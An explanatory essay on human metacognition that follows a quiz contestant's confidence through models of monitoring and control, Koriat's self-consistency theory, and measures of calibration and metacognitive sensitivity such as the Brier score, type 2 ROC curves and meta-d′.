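# Metacognition and epistemic control: whether monitoring one's own thinking makes one's beliefs more reliable

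## What it means to monitor and control one's own thinking

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes, such as remembering, perceiving and reasoning. Fleming (2023), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, gives the examples of a student who wonders whether she knows the material for an exam and goes back to her books, and a patient at the optician's who judges his own eyesight by saying which lens makes the world look clearer. Psychologists have run experiments on this ability since the 1960s. Philosophers are interested in it because people cannot simply decide what to believe, but monitoring their thinking seems to give them some influence over their beliefs.

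Take a contestant on a television quiz. The host asks for the capital of Australia, and she hits the buzzer before any name has come to her, because she has a sense that she knows this one. "Sydney" comes to mind. Then something about it bothers her. She can say "Sydney", go on searching her memory while the clock runs, or pass, and a wrong answer will cost her points. (The capital is Canberra.)

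Most of the subject's terms apply to those few seconds. When she assesses how well her remembering is going, she is monitoring. When she acts on that assessment by searching further, passing or answering, she is exercising metacognitive control. Her confidence is her degree of belief that her answer is correct. Fleming distinguishes this from certainty about things outside her, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The sense that made her press the buzzer and the unease that followed are metacognitive feelings, which are experiences that bear on her own cognition. She might also have stopped to reason that she knows Sydney mainly from photographs of its opera house, and that fame is poor evidence that a city is a capital. That would be reflection, which is deliberate thought about one's beliefs and the reasons for them.

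Researchers disagree about whether a feeling without any such thought counts as metacognition. The developmental psychologist John Flavell, who coined the word in the 1970s, used it to mean knowledge and cognition about cognitive phenomena, and he thought it was related to our ability to attribute mental states to other people. Other researchers apply the word to any process by which a mind regulates its own activity. Part of their evidence comes from 20-month-old toddlers, who do not yet talk about mental states but selectively turn to a caregiver for help when they cannot remember where a toy is, according to the entry on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The wider usage also covers the contestant, who feels uneasy before she has formed any opinion about her own mind.

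### The model of Nelson and Narens

The standard account of how monitoring and control fit together comes from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), which divides cognition into two connected levels. Ordinary cognitive work, such as retrieving city names, happens at the object level. The meta level contains a model that simulates this work as it progresses. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta level, which updates the model. Control is the flow back down, which starts, continues or stops an activity at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare the two to a telephone handset, with one end for listening and one for speaking.

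Nelson and Narens hold that the meta level contains a model of the object level. They appeal to a 1970 result of Conant and Ashby, on which any system that steers a changing process toward a goal must contain a model of that process. The object level, however, has no model of the meta level. Control by itself also yields no information. For example, a person who directs her memory to keep searching doesn't learn from doing so how the search is going. Monitoring and control are therefore logically independent, even though they usually occur together in practice.

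Nelson and Narens also describe arrangements that lack one feature or another. One has control without feedback. In another, the monitor can observe everything but cannot intervene, like a spy or a time traveller forbidden to alter history. In a third, two department chairmen discuss their departments, and neither has authority over the other. The second case matters most for the reliability of belief, because it shows that even flawless monitoring could have no effect.

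The model does not require the upward flow of information to be accurate. Nelson and Narens treat introspection as a student of optics treats a telescope, examining it to find out where it distorts, whereas early astronomers took what they saw through it at face value. They regard what people say about their own minds as behaviour to explain, and an experimenter can check it against how they perform. But they add that a distorted reading still matters, because the person may act on it.

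For a question like the one about Australia, they suppose roughly the following sequence. A very fast preliminary judgement, quicker than recall itself, determines whether the person searches her memory at all (they mention the buzzer on "Jeopardy"). If the search finds nothing, she continues only while she feels that she knows the answer and thinks it worth the time. The data partly support this, since people search longer before giving up when they feel more strongly that they know the answer. If she finds an answer, she compares her confidence in it with a threshold and gives the answer if it passes.

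Rewards and penalties may shift that threshold. She may also lower it after an unsuccessful search and offer an answer she had earlier held back. She can therefore withhold "Sydney" after two seconds but give it as her answer after eight, even though she has found no new evidence for it.

### The judgements that psychologists study

Nobody can observe the upward flow directly, so experimenters ask for judgements and compare them with performance. The oldest method comes from Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*. He asked two small groups, of 22 and 16 people, general-knowledge questions such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. When someone could not recall the answer, he asked whether they would recognise it, and then gave them a multiple-choice test. For the planet question, the options were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. People's predictions were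 a fairly good guide to what they had in memory. Dozens of later experiments repeated the design, and *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) sums up the usual result as accuracy reliably above chance but far from perfect.

Hart's measure is the feeling of knowing, a judgement about something one cannot at present recall. A judgement of learning is also a prediction, but it concerns whether one will later remember material that one has just studied and can still recall. People make ease-of-learning judgements before they begin to study. Confidence after answering, by contrast, concerns a response already given. Nelson and Narens report that the three predictive judgements correlate only weakly with one another, which suggests that they do not all measure the same thing. Someone who is good at predicting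 what she will learn easily is not necessarily good at judging what she has stored in memory.

Stated confidence is also an imperfect measure of how plausible an answer seems to the person giving it. Suppose the contestant finds both "Sydney" and "Canberra" very plausible but can give only one answer. She may report low confidence in the one she picks because the other seems so plausible too.

### Reliability, of beliefs and of reports

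Reliability here means the proportion of true beliefs among those that a person or process forms in a given range of circumstances. Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?" made the notion central to the theory of knowledge by arguing that a belief's justification depends on how reliable the process behind it is. Perception and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs, while wishful thinking and hasty generalisation often produce false ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that the proportion can be taken over actual situations alone or over other possible ones as well, and that Goldman left it vague how high it must be, beyond requiring well over half.

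How reliable the contestant is depends on the range of circumstances considered. Her memory for capitals may be excellent for countries whose largest city is the capital and poor for the rest, in which case she will be much more reliable on some sets of questions than on others.

Psychologists often use "reliable" for something else, namely consistency from one measurement to the next, and the two senses can come wholly apart. In their first experiment, in 1976, Nelson and Narens had people study pairs of numbers and words once and then judge which of them they would later recognise. The judgements were highly consistent, and they had almost no value as predictions. The two men took to comparing their subjects' view of their own memories to the image in a fun-house mirror, the same every time and wrong. (They eventually concluded that the pairs had never entered long-term memory well enough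 for anyone to monitor them.)

A second distinction is between the reliability of what someone believes and the reliability of what she says. Suppose a quiz contestant thinks of an answer to each of a hundred questions, and sixty of her answers are right. She passes on thirty that she doubts, of which twenty are wrong. She has then given seventy answers and got fifty right, so the accuracy of her reports rises from 60 to 71 per cent. If she also stops believing the answers she doubted, her remaining beliefs are more reliable than before, though she has fewer of them. If she still believes those answers, her reports have become more accurate but her beliefs are no more reliable.

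Nelson and Narens describe two findings that show people's reporting can change even when the number of answers they correctly recall does not. People who have taken marijuana give more wrong answers in recall tests, while climbers at high altitude on Mount Everest gave fewer than usual. Nelson and Narens say that marijuana affects the threshold for giving an answer. In an interview with Richard Marshall, the philosopher Joëlle Proust makes a similar distinction between two kinds of acceptance. Accepting something epistemically means settling on it by one's best judgement, while accepting it strategically means acting on it in view of the risks and benefits. A quiz with penalties mixes the two, as do many experiments.

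### Four questions about leverage

Leverage is the difference that monitoring, and the control based on it, make to the reliability of a person's beliefs. Whether people have any, and in what sense it is theirs, comes down to four questions:

1. Does confidence track truth?
2. Does it cause what the person does next?
3. Does that action make her beliefs more reliable?
4. Is the result her own doing?

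The contestant can fall at any of them.

She might think of "Sydney" quickly and feel sure of it, so that although she is ready to act on doubt, she has none to act on. This kind of failure is common. College students typically have a stronger feeling of knowing about questions they answered wrongly than about ones they left blank, although they are no better at recognising the right answers afterwards. In another experiment that Nelson and Narens report, people were told to study each item until they were sure of getting everything right in the test, and then recalled 49 per cent. This suggests severe overconfidence (average confidence above the proportion correct), though not quite conclusively, because some of them may have got bored and stopped while still in doubt, which would be a different kind of failure.

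A quiz contestant's confidence doesn't always govern what she does. She may doubt "Sydney" and say it anyway because the host is counting down, or because she decided beforehand to answer everything. Even when she doubts an answer and passes, the doubt may not have caused the pass, since slow retrieval could have caused both. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a close association between monitoring and control in the first experiment of *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices*. They asked 33 students to rate how likely they were to remember each of a set of unrelated word pairs, and to say which pairs they wanted to study again. On a scale from −1 to +1, the correlation between the ratings and the wish to restudy was −0.56, while that between the ratings and later recall was only 0.23. The students' ratings were therefore more strongly correlated with what they chose to restudy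 than with what they later remembered. But merely asking for ratings also raised the share of pairs that students wanted to see again from 40 to 48 per cent, so an experimenter who measures monitoring may also be altering control. Control can influence monitoring too. Koriat, Maayan and Nussinson (2006) present evidence that people sometimes judge their own state of mind from what they find themselves doing.

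Doubting an answer helps only if the person responds to the doubt well, and it can make her beliefs less accurate. Someone trying to name Australia's capital may rightly doubt her first answer, search her memory again and come up with "Melbourne", or she may start with "Canberra" and talk herself out of it. A second attempt does sometimes help. Nelson and Narens report that on a later test, with no study in between, people correctly answered 29 per cent of the questions they had previously got wrong, against 5 per cent of those they had left blank, perhaps because they had been hesitating between two candidates. Outside help often works better than searching memory again. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical older patient who foresees that she will forget her doctor's advice and asks for it in writing. She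 controls what she will later believe only indirectly, by making sure she will have an accurate record to consult.

Suppose the contestant's doubt makes her think again, and she arrives at "Canberra" and believes it. Counting true beliefs will not tell us whether this was her own doing. Koriat (2000) argues in *The Feeling of Knowing* that such feelings come from rules of thumb that operate implicitly and unintentionally, and that the conscious feeling then links them to deliberate control. So she did not produce the doubt on purpose, though she may have used it on purpose. Arguably, this is enough. Harry Frankfurt held that behaviour counts as action when its course is open to adjustments that compensate for interference, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science applies the idea to remembering and reasoning, with metacognition making the adjustments. Critics of the wider usage of "metacognition"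 have pointed out that if unconscious prediction is sufficient for it, keeping one's balance should count too. The usual reply is that metacognitive control, unlike balance, works through conscious experience. But imagine that the contestant wears an earpiece that buzzes whenever her retrieval is slow, and that she has trained herself to think again at every buzz. She hears the buzz as consciously as she would feel a doubt, and her beliefs might improve just as much. If the doubt is still hers in a way that the buzz is not, the appeal to conscious experience does not yet explain why.

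## How a sense of confidence arises

A quiz contestant may feel that she knows the capital of Australia before any city's name comes to mind. Perhaps she has detected the answer in her memory but can't retrieve it yet. Hart suggested in the 1960s that an internal monitor checks whether the item a person wants is in memory. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, compares this to a computer that scans its directory for a file's name before trying to fetch the file. Psychologists call this idea direct access. Some theories of recognition extend it to confidence, treating a person's confidence that she has seen a word before as a measure of how strong her memory of the word is.

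Direct access explains why feelings of knowing predict later recognition better than chance, since it holds that these feelings are based directly on the same memory the test will draw on. It can also explain some confident mistakes. A contestant who was once taught that Australia's capital is Sydney has a strong memory of a false answer. But the theory has trouble explaining influences that change confidence without changing the memory. Psychologists found several such influences and largely abandoned direct access in the 1990s, according to *Metacognitive Feelings* (Fernández Velasco and Loev, 2024).

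Most researchers now think people infer how much they know from cues, such as how familiar a question seems, how much it brings to mind and how quickly an answer comes. Fleming compares this to perception, which also works by unconscious inference and is also open to illusions.

### Familiarity, fragments and speed

A question can seem familiar because a person knows the answer, or only because they have seen its words before. Schwartz and Metcalfe separated these two causes in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, using pairs of words in which the first word later served as the cue for the second. People generated the second word themselves for some pairs and just read it for others. They also rated half of the cue words for pleasantness, which made those words more familiar. In the first two experiments, generating the second word improved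 recall without strengthening the feeling of knowing, while rating the cue strengthened the feeling of knowing without improving recall. If the feeling of knowing came from direct access to the answer, generating the second word should have strengthened it and rating the cue should not have.

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, found much the same in arithmetic. They trained people on problems such as 23 × 27, and had them judge very quickly whether they could remember the answer or would have to work it out. These judgements correlated more strongly with how often people had seen the parts of a problem than with whether they knew the answer. Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues (2016), in *Metamemory in a Familiar Place*, report that feelings of knowing are also stronger when people make the judgement in a familiar setting.

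When people fail to recall an answer, they usually still recall something related to it, such as a first letter, the look of a place or the name of somewhere nearby. Koriat (1993), in *How do we know that we know?*, argues that the feeling of knowing depends on how much of this material comes to mind. Koriat (1995) tested whether the correctness of the material also affects this feeling. For each of 95 questions, he first counted how many of 36 students offered an answer and how many of those answers were right. Fourteen students answered when asked who the first Roman emperor was, and all of them were wrong (it was Augustus). Only six answered when asked for Bob Dylan's original surname, and all six were right (Zimmerman).

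Koriat then took 37 ordinary questions, which mostly drew right answers, and 37 deceptive ones, which mostly drew wrong answers. The two sets were matched for how often people offered any answer. Another thirty students had five seconds to say how likely they were to pick the correct answer from two options. Their predictions averaged 76.1 per cent for the ordinary questions and 76.4 per cent for the deceptive ones. They then got 73.3 per cent of the ordinary questions right but only 43.9 per cent of the deceptive ones, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Among the deceptive questions, a stronger feeling of knowing went with a slightly lower chance of picking the right answer. A third set of questions, which brought almost nothing to mind, produced a similar score of 45.1 per cent but much weaker feelings of knowing, averaging 58.7 per cent.

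In Koriat's first experiment, students' feelings of knowing averaged 94.8 per cent after a right answer and 84.2 per cent after a wrong one. A defender of direct access could argue that the students' monitoring had detected the difference between right and wrong answers. Koriat thinks it more likely that right answers came more easily. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, note that studies have produced conflicting results on whether the accuracy of the fragments affects the feeling of knowing.

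The familiarity of a question and the fragments of information it brings to mind probably affect confidence at different times. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity has its effect early, and that the amount of information retrieved matters later, and only if the question was familiar enough. On this view, a quiz contestant asked for the capital of Australia hits the buzzer because the words "capital" and "Australia" are familiar, and keeps searching memory because the question has brought some information to mind.

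People also use the speed at which an answer comes to mind as a cue, and are more confident of quick answers whether they are right or wrong (Koriat, 2008). Kelley and Lindsay (1993) showed people possible answers to general-knowledge questions before asking the questions. These answers then came to mind faster and inspired more confidence, even when they were wrong.

People can also lose confidence in a well-supported answer because they find it difficult to think of reasons for it. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) describes an experiment in which people were less confident of an answer when they had to list four reasons for it than when they had to list one. Presumably the difficulty of finding a fourth reason lowered their confidence more than the extra reasons raised it. In two experiments by Pansky and Goldsmith, described in the Psychonomic Society's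 *I know this guy. But wait, what was his name?*, people seemed to judge how easily an answer came relative to their earlier answers. They might therefore answer the same question more confidently after a series of hard ones.

These cues are useful because most of what comes to mind, especially what comes quickly, is correct. Koriat concludes that people monitor their memory accurately as a by-product of memory itself being accurate. If so, doubt is a poor independent check on memory. It works best where memory is already good, and a question that misleads someone's memory is likely to mislead her monitoring too.

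### Koriat's self-consistency model

In the 1970s Koriat asked people to match pairs of opposites from languages they had never heard of with their English equivalents, deciding, for example, which of "tuun" and "luk" means "deep" and which means "shallow". They did a little better than chance, and they had some idea of when they were right. Of the matches they called wild guesses, 53.6 per cent were correct, compared with 65.9 per cent of those they thought reasonably likely to be right. It was hard to see how they could tell when they were right, because they had no relevant knowledge to monitor.

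He then repeated the task with many words for which he expected most people to choose the same wrong match. This time, people who chose the most popular match were more confident than those who didn't, whether or not it was correct. So when most people chose wrongly, those who were wrong were more confident than those who were right.

His explanation, which he later developed into the self-consistency model, treats the mind as an intuitive statistician. When choosing between two answers, a person draws a small sample of considerations from memory. Some are reasons and others are images or associations, but each favours one of the answers. She gives the answer that most of them favour. Her confidence depends on the size of that majority, which she senses indirectly from how much conflict and effort the choice involved and how long it took.

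Suppose a quiz asks a contestant whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, and seven considerations come to mind. Five favor Sydney: she hears about it more often, she can picture the opera house, it has hosted the Olympics, her cousin flew there, and it sounds like a capital. The other two favor Canberra, because she half remembers a news report about the parliament there and has an idea that Australia built its capital from scratch. She answers "Sydney" with moderate confidence. If all seven had favored Sydney, she would have been very sure. If the split had been four to three, she would have given the same answer with hardly any confidence. The report about the parliament is much better evidence than the opera house, but the model counts each of them once.

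Koriat measures consistency as 1 − √(p̂q̂), where p̂ is the share of the sample that favours the chosen answer and q̂ is the rest. For samples of seven the results are:

| Considerations for and against the chosen answer | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 0.51 |
| 5 to 2 | 0.55 |
| 6 to 1 | 0.65 |
| 7 to 0 | 1.00 |

The model also assumes that people with similar experience draw on much the same pool of considerations. If 70 per cent of the pool for this question favours Sydney and everyone draws seven considerations at random, the binomial distribution gives 87 per cent of people a majority for Sydney and 13 per cent a majority for Canberra. Of those who say "Sydney", 38 per cent will have at least six considerations on their side, compared with only 3 per cent of those who say "Canberra", so the people with the right answer will be less confident on average. If 70 per cent of the pool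 had favoured the right answer, the people who were right would have been more confident on average.

Koriat found this pattern in the answers that 41 people gave to 105 general-knowledge questions, many of them deceptive. Confidence averaged 70.9 per cent among people who chose the more popular answer to a question and 64.6 per cent among those who chose the other. The correlation between a person's confidence and accuracy averaged +0.47 on questions that most people got right and −0.24 on questions that most people got wrong. The difference in confidence between popular and unpopular answers remained after Koriat adjusted for each person's usual level of confidence, so it cannot be explained just by more confident people giving popular answers.

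Confidence also predicts whether people will give the same answer again. When people answered the questions a second time, they repeated 95 per cent of the answers they had been more confident of and 74 per cent of the rest. In an older study, three students did the foreign-word task twenty times each, and all three were more confident when they gave their usual answer. Similar results hold for judgements of length and area, and even for social attitudes, where there may be no correct answer. Koriat and Adiv (2015), in *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence*, conclude that confidence indicates how widely people share an answer rather than whether it is true. Koriat (2024) says that confidence reflects the reliability of choices, in the psychologists' sense of consistency.

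The model is simple, and some of its details are guesses. Nobody observes the sample of considerations that a person draws on. Koriat settled on about seven because people who had to list their reasons gave an average of 3.17 per question, and he assumed that others were hard to put into words. He also grants that researchers could adapt older theories to make the same predictions. The assumption that people share a common pool of considerations won't hold for everyone. Someone who grew up in Canberra has different ones to draw on, so she can be in the minority and still be rightly confident.

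The feeling of knowing that comes before an answer may not be sensitive to disagreement in this way. In Koriat's 1995 experiment, some deceptive questions drew many different wrong answers and others drew only a few. If people had noticed the conflict among the things that came to mind, their feelings of knowing should have been weaker for the first kind, but they averaged 78.4 per cent for the first kind and 77.5 per cent for the second. (An earlier study by Schreiber and Nelson, which used a different procedure, did find weaker feelings for cues with many associates.) A contestant might therefore hit the buzzer because a great deal is coming to mind, and lose confidence only when she has to choose and finds that it supports different answers.

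### Judging oneself as one would judge someone else

According to the self-consistency model, a person can be unsure of the answer she has given, but she can't think it more likely wrong than right, because she chose the answer that most of her sample supported. Yet people often notice their own mistakes at once. Fleming describes a signal in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about a tenth of a second after someone presses the wrong key in a fast task, before anyone has told her she was wrong.

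*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares models of how people form confidence in a choice. A typical task is to say whether something on a screen is moving left or right. In a first-order model, the person receives one noisy sample of evidence. She answers "right" if it is above zero and "left" if it is below, and the further it is from zero, the more confident she is. Her confidence can't fall below 50 per cent, because evidence for the other answer would have changed her answer too. It can fall below 50 per cent if the model lets more evidence arrive after the choice. Fleming and Daw's second-order model also allows this and is more general. It uses one sample for the choice and another for the confidence, each with its own noise. The two samples are usually correlated because they come from the same stimulus.

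The person who rates her confidence does not see the first sample. She has to infer how good her decision was, much as she would if a stranger had made it. She has her own view of the screen, she knows which key the stranger pressed, and she has some idea of how good the stranger is. If d is the true direction, a is the response and X is the second sample, then

P(d | X, a) ∝ P(d | X) × P(a | X, d)

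and her confidence is the resulting probability of the direction she chose.

Suppose she answers "right", but based on the second sample alone, the chance of rightward movement is only 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that she believes she is correct 80 per cent of the time on this task, and that errors in the two samples are unrelated. Her answer is then also evidence of rightward movement, with odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the two odds gives 4 to 3, so her confidence is 57 per cent. If the chance based on the second sample had been 10 per cent, the combined odds would have been 4 to 9 and her confidence 31 per cent, and she would have concluded that she had made a mistake.

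Some experiments support the idea that people use their own actions as evidence. Fleming reports that people's confidence often separates right from wrong decisions better when they give it after responding than before. Having longer to think could explain this difference, but it less easily explains why confidence became less informative when experimenters disrupted the response itself with magnetic stimulation over the part of the brain that prepares movements.

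In the second-order model, confidence can fail because the second sample is much noisier than the first or carries almost none of its information. Fleming and Daw mention blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can say what is in front of them far more often than chance but have little idea which answers are right. Confidence can also fail because the two samples share errors. When the samples are identical, the model reduces to the first-order one, and a person can never tell that she has made a mistake. Something similar presumably happens when the contestant checks "Sydney" by asking herself again what she knows about Australia, since her second thoughts draw on the same misleading information as her first.

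The woman at the screen may also misjudge her own accuracy. If she had believed that she was correct 90 per cent of the time, the same evidence would have given odds of 9 to 3 and a confidence of 75 per cent instead of 57. Fleming argues more generally that people bring to each judgement a mostly implicit and possibly inaccurate model of what affects their performance. He cites findings that people expect to remember words in large type better than words in small type, although the size makes no difference. He also cites findings that people underestimate how unclear their peripheral vision is and so are too confident about what they see there. In an experiment by Marcke and colleagues, false feedback about how people's scores compared with others' changed their confidence but not their accuracy or speed.

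The last result is hard to explain with the self-consistency model, because false feedback about people's ranking adds no considerations for or against a particular answer. It fits better with the idea that confidence partly depends on how good people think they are. But the idea of a self-model is so flexible that almost any mistaken confidence can be explained afterwards as the product of a false belief about oneself. Fleming also acknowledges that there has been little work on how such models are computed or how the brain stores them.

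### Feelings and beliefs about one's own mind

So far "confidence" has covered both the unease that "Sydney" gives the contestant and any conclusion she might reach by thinking about it. Fernández Velasco and Loev distinguish metacognitive feelings, which arise from an automatic evaluation of a mental process, from metacognitive judgements, which people reach by explicit and deliberate inference. These judgements are concept-based, meaning that they apply a person's beliefs about memory or about herself to the case at hand. The contestant would reach such a judgement by reflecting that fame is poor evidence. She could make the same judgement about a friend's answer without feeling any doubt.

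Fernández Velasco and Loev argue that metacognitive feelings are pleasant or unpleasant in themselves, like emotions. When people read three words with a hidden connection, such as "salt", "deep" and "foam", which all suggest the sea, the muscle used for smiling becomes more active than when they read three unconnected words. Bodily sensations can also alter these feelings. In one recognition test, Goldinger and Hansen sometimes made people's seats vibrate just as a word appeared, too faintly for them to notice. The vibration made them more likely to say they had seen the word before, whether or not they had. Fernández Velasco and Loev propose that the brain uses bodily changes to predict how quickly a mental process will reduce its errors, and that we feel good when it predicts fast progress and bad when it predicts slow progress.

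A feeling misleads when its cue stops correlating with the truth, as on a deceptive question. A concept-based judgement misleads when the belief behind it is false, or when the person has a true belief and doesn't think to use it. Failing to use a true belief seems to be common. In an experiment Koriat describes, students studied pairs of words and predicted how many they would recall. Their predictions were similar whether they expected the test immediately, after a week or after a year. All of them must have known that people forget over a year, but that knowledge had little influence on how well they felt they had learned the words.

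## Two ways in which confidence can be accurate

The students who expected to recall as many word pairs after a year as immediately were badly wrong about how much they would remember, but they could still have been right about which pairs they would remember best. Psychologists measure these two kinds of accuracy separately because a person can have either one without the other.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the proportion of answers that are correct. When a perfectly calibrated person gives answers with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent of them are right, and the same match holds at every other confidence level she uses. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well her confidence separates her correct answers from her mistakes, whatever numbers she uses. Pournaghdali and colleagues describe someone who reports 100 per cent confidence in every right answer and 60 per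 cent in every wrong one. Her sensitivity is perfect, but her calibration is poor because none of the answers she rates at 60 per cent is right.

### Three test-takers

Suppose Ada, Ben and Clara each answer 100 questions, get 70 right, and state their confidence in every answer.

- Ada says 70 per cent every time.
- Ben says 90 per cent for 60 of his answers, of which 54 are right, and 40 per cent for the other 40, of which 16 are right.
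- Clara's answers divide in the same way as Ben's, but she says 100 per cent where he says 90 and 80 per cent where he says 40.

Ada is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity. To be calibrated, she needs to know only her usual score, and her confidence doesn't indicate which 30 answers are wrong. Ben is also perfectly calibrated, and he can partly tell his right answers from his wrong ones. Clara can tell hers apart just as well as Ben, but is overconfident, with an average confidence of 92 per cent.

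Average confidence can hide poor calibration. If Ben had assigned his 90s and 40s at random, his confidence would still have averaged 70 per cent, the same as his score. But he would have got about 70 per cent right at both levels, so he would have been overconfident when he said 90 and underconfident when he said 40. Psychologists check for this with a calibration curve, which plots the proportion correct against each level of stated confidence. A perfectly calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal, and both of Clara's lie below it.

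### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring weather forecasts in 1950, and Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, apply it to confidence. For each answer, one takes the stated probability of being right, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. For Ben it is

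(54 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 16 × 0.36 + 24 × 0.16) / 100 = 0.15

Ada scores 0.21 and Clara 0.22. The rule encourages honesty, since a person who thinks she has a probability p of being right gets the best expected score by stating p. But it ranks Clara slightly below Ada, although Clara has a good idea where her mistakes are and Ada has no idea.

The reason becomes clear when the score is split into parts. Let p be the overall proportion correct. At each confidence level j, let wⱼ be the share of answers given at that level, fⱼ the stated confidence and pⱼ the proportion correct. Then

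Brier score = p(1 − p) + calibration error − resolution

calibration error = Σ wⱼ(fⱼ − pⱼ)²

resolution = Σ wⱼ(pⱼ − p)²

The term p(1 − p) depends only on how many answers are right, so it is 0.21 for all three.

| | Ada | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Calibration error (added) | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Resolution (subtracted) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

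Stated confidence, fⱼ, appears only in the calibration error. Resolution depends on how a person sorts her answers into groups, not on the confidence she states for each group. (Fleming and Lau describe resolution as the variance of the probability assessments, but their formula, like the one above, uses the proportions correct.) If Clara said 90 per cent whenever she was inclined to say 100, and 40 whenever she was inclined to say 80, she would score as well as Ben. Ada can't improve her score by changing her number, because she has put all her answers in one group.

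### The type 2 ROC curve

Resolution cannot exceed p(1 − p), so it is awkward for comparing people who get different proportions of answers right. A common alternative, from signal detection theory, uses only the order of a person's confidence ratings. In that theory, judging something about the world is a type 1 task, and judging whether one's own answer is correct is a type 2 task.

Ben's 90 per cent answers count as high confidence. His type 2 hit rate is the share of his right answers that he gave with high confidence, 54 out of 70, or 77 per cent. His type 2 false alarm rate is the share of his wrong answers that he gave with high confidence, 6 out of 30, or 20 per cent. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate gives one point, and joining it to the bottom left and top right corners of the graph gives his type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Someone who used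 more levels of confidence would have more points, one for each possible cutoff between high and low confidence.

The area under Ben's curve is 0.79. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Ben's 70 right and 30 wrong answers make 2,100 such pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,296 of them and lower confidence in 96, and the other 708 are ties. Clara's area is also 0.79, because she ranks her answers in the same order. All of Ada's pairs are ties, so her area is 0.5, the value for someone whose confidence is no guide to correctness.

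Many memory researchers have used a rank correlation called gamma instead. Fleming and Lau advise against it, partly because simulations have shown that gamma can change when a person merely becomes more inclined to give high ratings.

### Allowing for how much a person knows

The area under the curve also depends on how good a person is at the task. If Ben had guessed every answer, he would have been right only by luck and could not have told his right answers from his wrong ones. Guggenmos (2021) points out in *Measuring metacognitive performance* that even someone with ideal metacognition can't tell which of her guesses are lucky, so the area shrinks as the share of guesses grows. Researchers comparing how well two people monitor themselves therefore need to allow for differences in how much they know.

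Signal detection theory offers a way to do this. Its basic model is the first-order model described earlier, in which a woman watching a screen receives one noisy sample of evidence and answers "right" if it is above zero. Over many trials her samples form two overlapping bell curves, one for rightward motion and one for leftward. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well she can tell the directions apart. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give the formula

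d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the proportion of rightward trials on which she answers "right", F is the proportion of leftward trials on which she does so, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations.

Suppose H is 69 per cent and F is 31 per cent. Then d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. Now suppose wrongly answering "right" starts to have worse consequences, so she demands stronger evidence and raises her cutoff by half a standard deviation. H falls to 50 per cent and F to 16 per cent, and she gets 67 per cent of trials correct instead of 69, but d′ is still 0 − (−1) = 1. So d′ measures what she can see separately from how willing she is to give a particular answer.

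Confidence ratings add further cutoffs. The woman says she is sure when her sample lies far enough from zero in either direction. If she bases her confidence on the same evidence she used for her answer, d′ and the cutoffs determine how often she will be sure when she is right and how often when she is wrong. Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, reverse this calculation. They start with a person's actual confidence ratings and find the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce them, which they call meta-d′.

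For example, an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 who is sure of 45 per cent of her right answers will also be sure of 22 per cent of her wrong ones. Suppose the woman at the screen has the same d′ and is sure of as many of her right answers, but is sure of 28 per cent of her wrong ones. An ideal observer would show that pattern with a d′ of only 0.7. Her meta-d′ is therefore 0.7, and so is the ratio meta-d′/d′, which Fleming and Lau call metacognitive efficiency. They take a value of 0.7 to mean that 30 per cent of the evidence available for the decision is lost when the person judges her confidence.

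Ratios of meta-d′ to d′ below 1 are typical. *Response Time as a Proxy for Decision Confidence* (2026) analyses 16 data sets, in which d′ averaged 1.23 and meta-d′ 0.95, a ratio of about 0.77. When the analysis combined people's confidence with their response times, meta-d′ rose to 1.08, so response times contained information about accuracy that confidence did not. The earpiece that buzzes when a quiz contestant's retrieval is slow might therefore give her information that her own sense of doubt doesn't.

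The ratio can also exceed 1, for instance if more evidence arrives after the choice and the person uses it to judge her answer.

### Problems with the ratio

A perfect observer who gets 70 per cent right on a two-choice task of constant difficulty should have an area of about 0.67 under the type 2 ROC curve. Ben's area is 0.79, but this doesn't mean he outperformed the perfect observer, because his test was not a two-choice task of constant difficulty. Ordinary quizzes mix easy and hard questions, and they often offer more than two answers.

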